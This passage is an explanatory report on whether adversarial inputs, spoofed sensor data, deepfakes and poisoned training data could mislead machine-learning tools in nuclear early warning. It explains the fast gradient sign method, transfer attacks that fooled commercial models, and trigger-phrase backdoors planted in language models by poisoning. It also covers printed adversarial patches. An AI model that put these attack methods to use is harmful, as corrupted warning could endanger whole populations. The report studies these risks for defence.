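# Can manipulated sensor data and fabricated media mislead automated nuclear early warning?

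## What is nuclear early warning, and where could machine learning enter it?

Nuclear early warning means detecting a nuclear attack, or preparations for one, early enough for a government to respond. The United States relies on infrared satellites, long-range radars, intelligence reports and command centres where officers assess the information. The warning sensors are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The American NC3 system has grown piecemeal since the 1950s and now has more than 250 components, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

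Computers have sorted warning data almost from the start. Machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote, is a newer prospect. These programs can be very good at finding patterns in noisy data, but they can also go wrong when someone deliberately alters their input. Other AI tools can now fabricate video and audio of events that never took place. An enemy, or a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight, might use either method. Could altered signals, corrupted data or fabricated media make warning software report an attack that is not happening, or miss a real one? And would the other sensors or the people on duty catch the mistake?

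A president who believes a false report may have only minutes to decide whether to fire missiles that nobody can recall. A real attack that goes unreported could destroy forces and leaders before anyone decides how to respond. Governments keep most details of their warning systems secret, so the public evidence consists largely of experiments on systems that outside researchers can obtain and inferences from those experiments about the systems they can't.

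### One launch, followed through the US system

Suppose a country fires an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) at the United States. While its engines burn, the missile gives off intense heat, which the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect within minutes of liftoff. At first the heat appears only as a bright spot, and software has to distinguish a rocket's plume from anything else that shines or moves in the satellite's view. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), gives solar reflections and space debris as examples of things that can be mistaken for a threat.

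Once the engines stop, the missile coasts through space and ground-based radars follow it. The main ones are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, so it measures where an object is and how fast it moves, whatever its temperature. A patch of heat that doesn't come from a solid object should therefore produce no matching radar track.

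The next step is mostly calculation. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe software that calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target. Other tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. When the data meet preset criteria, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic path, the system automatically generates an alert and sends it over secure channels to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Human analysts verify the output, but because time is so short, as Saltini and colleagues acknowledge, ready-made software does much of the calculation and flags what is most urgent.

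From here on, the process consists of people talking to one another. The United States has traditionally separated assessing an attack, the job of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), from carrying out a response, now the job of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM). Hays describes this separation as a guard against automatic or accidental launch. A series of conferences over secure lines then brings in increasingly senior people. The early conferences assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president, the secretary of defense and the senior commanders, and confirms the details of the launch. If the president gave nuclear orders, a last conference would oversee sending them.

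All of this has to happen in very little time. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional missiles, submarine-launched missiles or hypersonic weapons. Cortino and Murphy give an ICBM's flight time as under thirty minutes. These figures include the minutes before the satellites report, the wait for a radar track and the time needed to assemble a conference. The president is left with "at best tens of minutes, if not substantially less", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

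The main technical safeguard within those minutes is the rule that an attack must show up on two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects, usually infrared and radar. Specialists call this dual phenomenology, though Hays says the phrase appears in no unclassified US government document. How strict the rule is remains somewhat unclear. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert follows only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Pentagon's handbook, as Hays quotes it, says more mildly that two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make the assessment as credible as possible. Hays also thinks SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Since the satellites detect a missile in its first minutes and the radars only later in its flight, there must be a period when only one type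 of sensor has detected it. The most natural reading is that a single sensor can prompt people to start responding, but a confident assessment needs both types.

The president could respond to such an assessment in several ways. One is launch on warning, which means launching when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Others are to wait for the first detonations, or to absorb the whole attack and retaliate afterwards. US plans contain elements of all of these, and according to Hays the government deliberately keeps its preference vague as a deterrent. False data is most dangerous under launch on warning, because only then can a decision to use nuclear weapons rest entirely on sensor and software output. A leader who waits for a detonation also has evidence from the explosion itself, which nobody can fake with a corrupted data feed.

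### Tactical and strategic warning

Everything so far concerns tactical warning, which is notice that an attack is already under way. Strategic warning is notice that an attack may be in preparation, and it comes from intelligence over hours, days or weeks: mobile missile launchers leaving their bases, bombers moving forward, intercepted orders, public threats. (Usage varies. Saltini and colleagues apply "strategic warning" to the entire business of detecting a nuclear attack, satellites and radars included.)

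A deceiver would face quite different targets in tactical and strategic warning. Tactical warning depends on a small number of purpose-built sensors, which measure physical quantities, and on procedures that the military has rehearsed for decades. Strategic warning draws on a large, disorganized body of material, some of it public, and on analysts' judgment about what a foreign government intends. It has no fixed equivalent of the two-sensor rule, but it usually leaves time to check the evidence.

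They also affect each other. In Hays's scenario, the satellites pick up ambiguous heat signatures after months of cyberattacks, when diplomacy has collapsed and Russian forces are already on heightened alert. Officers would be readier to believe a doubtful signal then than on a quiet day, and reasonably so, because the prior evidence of danger is real. Someone who could distort the strategic picture could therefore change how people interpret radar data without tampering with any radar.

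### Classifiers, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as "missile launch" or "no launch". It can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm when there is no attack, and a false negative is a missed attack.

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose a program scores every heat source from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm above 80. An oil-field flare scores 60 and correctly triggers no alarm, but the program also misses a small missile seen through cloud, which scores 58. Lowering the threshold to 55 would catch the missile, but the flare would then set off an alarm too. Changing the threshold only trades missed missiles for false alarms, while better sensors and software can reduce both errors by raising the missile's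 score well above the flare's.

This trade-off is unusually hard to make for nuclear warning. A false alarm or a missed attack could be catastrophic, and real attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to tune the system against. Every alarm of a nuclear missile attack to date has been false. To deceive the system, someone only has to push a flare's score from 60 to just above the threshold, or a real missile's score to just below it, so the flare doesn't have to look exactly like a missile.

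Conventional software also uses thresholds and can be deceived, but machine learning makes it harder to foresee how. Engineers can read a fixed rule and work out what would trigger it. A deep neural network, the type of learned program behind most recent progress, stores its equivalent of a rule in a huge number of numerical settings that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, observe that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and which always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network can usually meet the last condition, but its reasoning is not transparent.

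### What fixed rules do already, and what learning might add

Early warning has used automation since the 1950s, when SAGE, the US air defence network, used large computers to process radar data on Soviet bombers. The missile warning radars that followed filtered cluttered returns automatically, because this was too hard for unaided operators. From the 1970s, the first infrared warning satellites had software to tell missile plumes from the background. Hays treats this software as a forerunner of modern pattern recognition, but it followed fixed rules. According to Mishra and Reiner, missile warning still relies on rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to people for validation.

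The main argument for going further is the volume of data. Hays describes a shift from a few very capable satellites to many cheaper ones in several orbits, which would be harder for an enemy to destroy but would deliver more data, of more uneven quality. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, spoke in 2024 of "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor". In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) adds that machine learning could reduce false alarms by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones or by detecting that a sensor has begun to malfunction. These would be real benefits because technical faults have caused several past false alarms.

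The table sets out the steps at which learning could plausibly enter. It shows possibilities, not a list of what any government has installed.

| Step | What fixed-rule software does | What machine learning might add |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection | Separates missile plumes from background heat | Matching a signature against records of past launches |
| Radar tracking | Filters clutter and follows objects | Telling missiles from other objects, and warheads from decoys |
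| Trajectory and impact | Calculates both from the laws of motion | Probably little, except for weapons that manoeuvre |
| Sensor fusion (combining readings from several sensors into one assessment) | Matches satellite detections with radar tracks | Weighing many more sources of uneven quality and scoring the result |
| Strategic warning | Stores and retrieves reports | Finding objects in imagery, summarising text, spotting unusual activity |
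| Advice to leaders | Displays forces and prepared options | Suggesting courses of action and predicting an opponent's response |

### How much AI the US system contains now

In its March 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM said it would use AI and machine learning to enable and speed up human decision-making, and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Other officers were blunter that year. TWZ reported that Major General Ty Neuman, who directed strategic plans at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and ICBMs, said AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3. All of them promised that humans would keep the final decision.

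Six months after the STRATCOM statement, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, seemed to contradict it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* found no evidence that any nuclear-armed government, including the American one, "intends to integrate AI directly" into NC3 or into the official procedures for nuclear decisions. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with generals publicly announcing that intention. It is more defensible if "directly" refers to the points at which the system declares an attack or a leader chooses a response. Hays drew the line there in January 2026, writing that STRATCOM was exploring AI but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision nodes of NC3. Shanahan also made a claim that has received less attention but matters more here, that it was "all but certain" that AI would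 enter the systems around NC3, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons networks, and influence nuclear decisions from there, possibly without the decision-makers knowing.

Some analysts believe that integration has already gone further. Saltini and colleagues called it "highly likely" in July 2025 that cutting-edge AI was on its way into NC3. They present this as an inference, and some of their evidence for it is weak. They cite partnerships in which OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but these concern scientific research and the testing of models for nuclear risks, which is not evidence about the software that processes data from warning satellites. Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, is more relevant. Mishra and Reiner count it among the uses of AI in NC3,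 based on a 2021 report.

The record from 2026 mostly supports the distinction between direct and indirect integration. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office functions. At STRATCOM's annual symposium, Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at the command, listed AI among current modernisation efforts, but Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports AI and the renewal of NC3 as separate items. In November 2026 Agahi still described early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

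Agahi reports, however, that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile. This is one of the central tasks of missile warning, though Agahi describes the software as in development, not in service. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a tool to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" on space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the tool should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and its alerts should be able to feed automated workflows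 as well as human analysts. The request concerns missile defence and does not mention NC3. But the US warning network watches for both conventional and nuclear missiles, and many NC3 systems serve both missions, so such a tool could influence nuclear assessments without anyone having decided that it should.

On the public evidence, fixed rules and trained people still run American tactical warning, though machine-learning software is under development for parts of it. The Pentagon already uses AI in intelligence analysis, the source of strategic warning, including during the 2026 war with Iran.

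### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Like the United States, Russia has a large, decades-old system with hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker, but it differs in its history of automating retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, which monitored for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the top leadership, automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official. Under such an arrangement, sensor reports can change who is allowed to launch before any national leader has seen them.

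China has a simpler system and no Cold War hardware to work around, and Saltini and colleagues think this lets it deploy new technology faster. If so, China could adopt machine learning for early warning sooner than the United States. Early in 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, according to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

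India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies chaired by their prime ministers, with command centres close to the political leadership. Saltini and colleagues mention the concern that this creates single points of failure. Because the two countries are neighbours, missiles could travel between them in minutes, leaving hardly any time to check a doubtful first report against a second sensor or for a sceptical officer to question it. All these comparisons concern who commands and how quickly, so they offer little evidence of how easily anyone could mislead each country's sensors.

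### Four places where false information can enter

There appear to be four places on the path from launch to president where a deceiver could insert false information. The first three mainly concern tactical warning, and the last strategic warning.

False information can enter through the scene that a sensor observes. The sensor works properly and gives the software an accurate measurement, but someone has arranged the scene to mislead. Missile designers, for example, have long used decoys that look like warheads to confuse defences. A learned classifier could also be fooled by an object whose appearance exploits a quirk in what the program has learned, even though the same object might not fool a person.

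False data can enter through the data link or the computer, after the measurement and before anyone sees the result, so that the screen shows missiles when there are none. Feeding a sensor or data link a false signal that it accepts as real is called spoofing. An intruder inside the network might also change the data directly. Accidents have already shown that this part of the chain can produce a convincing false warning of an attack. A training tape caused one at NORAD in 1979, and a faulty computer chip caused another there in 1980.

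A third opening, found only in programs that learn, is the training data. Someone who corrupts the training examples, which researchers call data poisoning, may cause an error that appears months or years later, when the program receives a particular input. Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers must train on test firings, space launches and simulations, and they have no real case to check the program against. Neuman conceded in 2025 that AI is only as good as the data people feed into it, and that with corrupted data there is no way to tell whether the output is sound. Neuman's remedy was a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before the system's output takes effect, but this helps only if that person has some other way to judge whether the output is right.

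The fourth is the stream of intelligence and media. Monitoring the situation is an official function of NC3, and Cortino and Murphy list open sources among its inputs, along with sensor data, commanders' assessments and classified intelligence. Shanahan warns that in a crisis, adversaries could fabricate statements by political or military leaders using deepfakes, which are AI-made video or audio that passes as a record of real people or events. Language models could also produce disinformation to distort the indicators that strategic warning depends on. Such material can mislead software that sorts intelligence, analysts who read the results, or a leader who sees the video, all without passing through a radar.

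## How can altered inputs make a classifier err?

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test examples it classifies correctly. Developers normally draw these examples from the same source as the training examples, so accuracy measures how well the classifier handles inputs of that kind. It indicates very little about how the classifier handles inputs chosen because they make it fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It classified 94.78 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, but its accuracy was zero against attacks that could change each colour value by about 3 percent of its range.

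An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give the wrong answer. Researchers have studied such inputs for more than a decade. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes a network that mistook school buses for ostriches after changes a person would hardly notice, and argues that nobody can rule out similar errors in nuclear early warning.

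### Many small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose a program takes 1,000 brightness readings, each between 0 and 1, and gives each one a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. It reports "missile launch" if the total is above zero and "no launch" if it is below. In this example, a real launch scores +2.

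Now an attacker shifts every reading by 0.05, lowering those with a positive weight and raising those with a negative one. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but all 1,000 together lower it by 2.5. The score drops from +2 to −0.5, and the program reports no launch. Shifting every reading the opposite way would raise a harmless scene's score from −2 to +0.5 and set off a false alarm.

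Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If a coin toss decided whether each reading went up or down, most of the shifts would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.08. A program can therefore pass many tests on noisy data and still fail against an opponent who knows which way to push each reading.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their general rule is that shifting each of *n* inputs by ε (epsilon) can change the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The more inputs there are, the smaller each change can be. With 10,000 readings of the same weight, shifting each by 0.005 would flip the answer. They tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6 percent of the ordinary digits and 99 percent of the altered ones,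 which people could still read easily.

If having more inputs makes a classifier easier to fool, the type of data matters too. A warning satellite first registers a missile as a bright spot of heat, which is probably only a small set of numbers, whereas a photograph of a missile base can contain millions. Software that searches imagery for strategic warning should therefore be easier to fool than software that judges a spot of heat, though this is an inference from the number of inputs and not a measured result.

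### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights from which an attacker could read off the harmful direction, because many layers of calculation lie between input and output. Goodfellow and colleagues got round this by treating the network as if it were linear in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Their fast gradient sign method fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

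- x is the original input, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered version.
- J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. It depends on the model's internal settings θ (theta), the input x and the correct answer y.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. For each input number, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, +1 for up and −1 for down.
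- ε is the size of the step, and so the most that any one number can change.

In the worked example, ε was 0.05 and each component of the gradient had the opposite sign to the corresponding weight. Training uses a very similar calculation but adjusts θ to reduce the loss, while the attack leaves θ unchanged and adjusts x to increase it.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the method on a neural network trained to read digits. The network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. For an alarm system, that confidence is as worrying as the error rate, because a decision threshold filters out only low-confidence scores. Training the network on images with random noise added left the error rate at 86 to 90 percent, as the coin-toss arithmetic would suggest.

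Researchers still dispute why altered inputs fool deep networks so easily. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation, under which a network should behave linearly between an input and its altered version. It found more bends in the network's response in that direction than in a random one. Attacks based on a linear approximation still work, so the approximation is evidently good enough for an attacker even where it describes the network poorly.

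Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They sampled the images that a network assigns to one category with more than 90 percent confidence and estimated how many independent directions that set extends in. Real photographs of cats vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions. The network's "cat" set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available and included images that look like noise to a person. A set that large passes close to almost every possible image, so a small, well-chosen change can move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attack better, although this correlation doesn't establish causation. If the explanation is right, the weakness comes from how trained networks divide the space of inputs, and fixing individual failures won't remove it.

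### Attacking a model that nobody outside can inspect

To compute the gradient exactly, an attacker needs the model's parameters, θ. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target model, while a black-box attack is made without access to its internals. Some black-box methods send the target many trial inputs and use its outputs to refine the attack. Outsiders presumably can't do that with a nuclear warning system, so the relevant method here is one that requires no contact with the target. The attacker trains a stand-in model, builds an adversarial example against it, and hopes that the target misclassifies the example too. If it does, researchers say the attack transfers.

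In the early 2020s, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, measured how much secrecy helps the defender. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they trained a simple network to sort small colour photographs into ten categories, which it did with 73 percent accuracy. They then attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, each time assuming a different level of knowledge on the attacker's part.

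| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal settings | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing among ten categories would be right about 10 percent of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing left the network not much better than chance. Keeping everything secret raised accuracy under attack by ten percentage points. When the team blurred the attacker's training images to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy recovered only to 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues at RAND caution that the network and images were simple and that results will vary by case. They also altered the image files directly, which is much easier than altering what a distant camera records.

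Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested that attacks transfer because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar internal weights, so a change that fools one model will often fool another. A wide range of changes can work, so the attacker doesn't have to find an exact one. The team built adversarial examples against a deep network and showed them to a much simpler linear one. When both models got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. Using several models to read the same data therefore gives less protection than it appears to. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 87.9 percent of digits altered to fool just one of them.

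Attacks built on one model don't always fool another, though. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks built on one widely used network against others. One standard method fooled the original network 99.9 percent of the time, an older network of broadly similar type 57.9 percent, and a vision transformer, which processes images quite differently, only 14.5 percent. A stronger method reached 84.6 percent on the similar network and 46.3 percent on the transformer. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that none of these methods guarantees success on an unseen model, which matters to an attacker who gets one chance and cannot rehearse against the real target.

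Until recently it was unclear whether such attacks would work on large commercial models. In November 2025, *Adversarial Confusion Attack* reported that changes too small to see, meant to make models produce confused output, failed to transfer to proprietary systems. Attacks that aim to make a model mistake one image for another have since done much better. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately used techniques about ten years old and built their attacks on freely available models. They altered eight photographs of famous historical events and asked six commercial and open models whether the pictures were genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5 percent of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5 percent and a Gemini 3 model in every trial.

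By September 2026 the success rates had risen further. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that fooled ten leading commercial models 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.2 and 44.0 percent for two earlier methods built on the same stand-ins. Having the models reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect them, perhaps because the extra reasoning starts from the same misread image, and it sometimes made them easier to fool.

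Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich altered portraits of ten public figures to make each pass for another of the ten. Four models failed to name the real person in 84 to 96 percent of cases, but they named the intended person in only 22 to 54 percent. Hiding an identity was much easier than imposing a particular false one. If warning software sorts objects into many categories, such as missiles, aircraft, satellites and debris, the same asymmetry would make it easier to hide a missile than to make something else register as one, because any wrong label hides the missile. The asymmetry disappears if there are only two categories, because every wrong label is then the other category.

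Missile warning software may be less exposed to this kind of attack than the commercial models were. Those models learned from the same sort of public images as the stand-ins, and even RAND's ignorant attacker could collect photographs of the same ten kinds of object. Infrared recordings of missile launches taken from orbit are much harder to get, and a criminal group or small state would struggle to build a good stand-in without them. This obstacle is lower for Russia and China, which operate their own warning satellites.

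The analogy is closer for software that searches photographs and video for signs of preparation. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, thinks the danger lies in such software. Surveillance feeds are too large for people to check in full, so distorted results could affect how decision-makers understand a situation without anyone having looked at the original image.

### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

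The attacks described so far change an input after the model has been trained. Data poisoning instead corrupts the training data. In its most troubling form, the attacker adds training examples that link a trigger, such as a phrase or a mark in an image, to a chosen wrong answer. The trained model then has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until the trigger appears and then gives the wrong answer. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this because the testers don't know the trigger.

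Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of an attack depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training data rather than their share of it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, which would make very large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of them in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

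The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. This suggests that diluting suspect data with plenty of clean data could be a remedy.

Adding clean images to poisoned training data can make the attack more effective. In an experiment from November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*) took a small network that could read handwritten digits and trained it further on a set containing 500 poisoned images. These showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The other images were correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When the team then put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network called 9.8 percent of them 7s. When they repeated the training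 with 9,000 added images of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3 percent of the test digits 7s, so a routine accuracy test would have found very little wrong.

In the poisoned set, every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has both the patch and the label "7", so the network can learn to associate the label with either the patch or the shape of the digit. The clean images rule out the shape, which leaves the patch. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s does not help the network distinguish between the two, and the rate fell to 6.2 percent in that version of the experiment.

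Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple statistical model. L is the fraction of the poisoned behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

The number of poisoned examples is nₚ, the number of clean ones is n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's initial resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and c, which is much larger, represents its initial resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 76 percent.

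They ran a language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples. The poisoned data were 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German, and each request for a list included the name Michael. Trained on these alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt contained the name. The team chose the constants for illustration, so the close match isn't independent confirmation. The lists contained no German, so a filter that searched for it would have had nothing to remove.

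A developer who tests a suspect batch of data by itself could therefore find it harmless, mix it with good data and create the backdoor in the process. But the experiments used small models, the clean data generally had to resemble the poison, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in one version of the German experiment. These results also count against some of the more alarming claims about nuclear systems, such as the warning from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, that a single tampered data point can compromise a system. That may be possible in special cases, but Souly and colleagues could not do it with 100 documents.

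Gaining access to the training data is probably the harder step in attacking a warning system. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can post, whereas a military contractor would presumably train a missile classifier on restricted recordings and simulations. An attacker would need an insider, a compromised supplier or access to the simulation software. But the data set would be small and might depend on very few suppliers, so a few hundred corrupted examples could make up a substantial part of it.

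### Failure without an attacker

A classifier can also err without any deception, when an input is unlike anything in its training data. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, which Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) attributes to unusual sunbeams passing through cloud, was a failure of this kind in an older system. A learned model might mistake a strange atmospheric effect for missiles, or missiles for a meteor, to use the European Leadership Network's examples.

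Classifiers often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. It reported a digit in 98.35 percent of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent. On the linear account, this happens because a score that is a weighted sum tends to become more extreme as the inputs move further from the training data. A different type of model, which responds only to inputs close to examples it has learned, made no such errors on the noise. But models of that type generalise poorly, so they would probably miss a missile that looked slightly different from earlier ones.

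A good test record is less reassuring against deliberate attack than against accident. Danks notes that the precise alterations in an adversarial example are very unlikely to arise by chance. A military opponent, however, has the time and the motive to construct them. Suppose a program wrongly reports a launch once in every million harmless heat sources. That rate might be a fair estimate of the risk from sunlight and oil fires, but it is of very little use for estimating the risk from an opponent who looks for the one-in-a-million case and reproduces it.

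No nuclear attack has been recorded, which makes both problems worse. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists a lack of good-quality data among the factors affecting the use of AI in nuclear forces. Tamburrini adds that even if developers could collect or generate enough examples, the program's answers would remain statistical, and some would be wrong. People would have to check the answers, which could use up the minutes automation was supposed to save.

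Developers of programs that identify military vehicles in radar images often fill such a gap with simulations, because the programs need thousands of labelled examples. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), the resulting models do not generalise well to real measurements. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) attributes this to dataset shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data the program receives in use. A detailed simulator is slow and captures only part of the variety in real measurements, while a fast, crude one produces images that don't overlap with the real ones at all. Both papers propose better simulation as the remedy, and researchers can measure progress against a public collection of real radar images.

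Developers of missile warning software could make the same comparison for single launches, using recordings of tests, but not for a large attack, in which hundreds of missiles might launch at once while the enemy jammed radars and struck satellites.

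## Do such attacks work against real sensors?

Most of the attacks described so far altered the numbers in a data file. An attacker outside the network has to alter something in the physical world, such as the surface of a vehicle or the echo that reaches a radar. The change still has to work despite distance, weather, an unknown viewing angle and whatever processing the sensor applies before software classifies the result.

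### Fooling the sensor and fooling the classifier

Armed forces have been making radars record false information since the Second World War. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey, describes jammers that capture a radar's signal and send back an altered copy, so that the radar measures the wrong distance or registers a target that isn't there. An officer at the display sees the same false target that the software processes, so having a person check the software's answer doesn't help.

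An attack on the classifier alone leaves the measurement accurate. For example, a program trained to find cars may miss one with a garish poster on its roof, but a person looking at the same photograph still sees the car. Machine learning mainly adds weaknesses of this type, and a human can catch them by checking the original image.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud, but the pictures are full of artefacts and only trained analysts can interpret them. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of such a radar therefore probably relies on algorithms to interpret the pictures, and that an attacker has less need to be subtle. An attack that fools only the classifier could in practice get past the person using it as well.

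### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

The most useful public test of these attacks under military conditions comes from Zhang and colleagues at RAND, whose experiment on attackers' knowledge appeared in the previous section. They imagined US forces using cameras, SAR and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy was trying to hide. People could look at only a small part of the material, so software scanned all of it and people reviewed only what the software found.

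For the camera trial, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed adversarial patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Such a patch is a bold, colourful pattern computed to disrupt a detection program when it appears in a scene. The team designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three detection models they meant to fool, which gave the attacker a large advantage.

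When the team added patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. Printed patches were much less effective. At about 100 feet, they still caused the models to detect the Jeep as two separate objects. When the drone flew higher, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The digital and physical results aren't fully comparable. The digital test used images from the models' training data. The physical trial used a Jeep in the desert, but two of the models weren't designed for desert scenes and none had a category for Jeeps. One often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The physical trial therefore mainly measured whether a model could locate the vehicle, rather than identify it. Even so, the patches lost effect with height for a simple physical reason that would apply to other patterns too.

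Surveillance aircraft fly far higher than small drones and may view a target from a great distance. Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimated that an attacker would need patches at least the size of football fields, which rules out hiding anything that moves. They also argued that in video at 30 frames per second, a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would still leave the vehicle visible about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to follow it. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

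### Radar reflectors and altered voices

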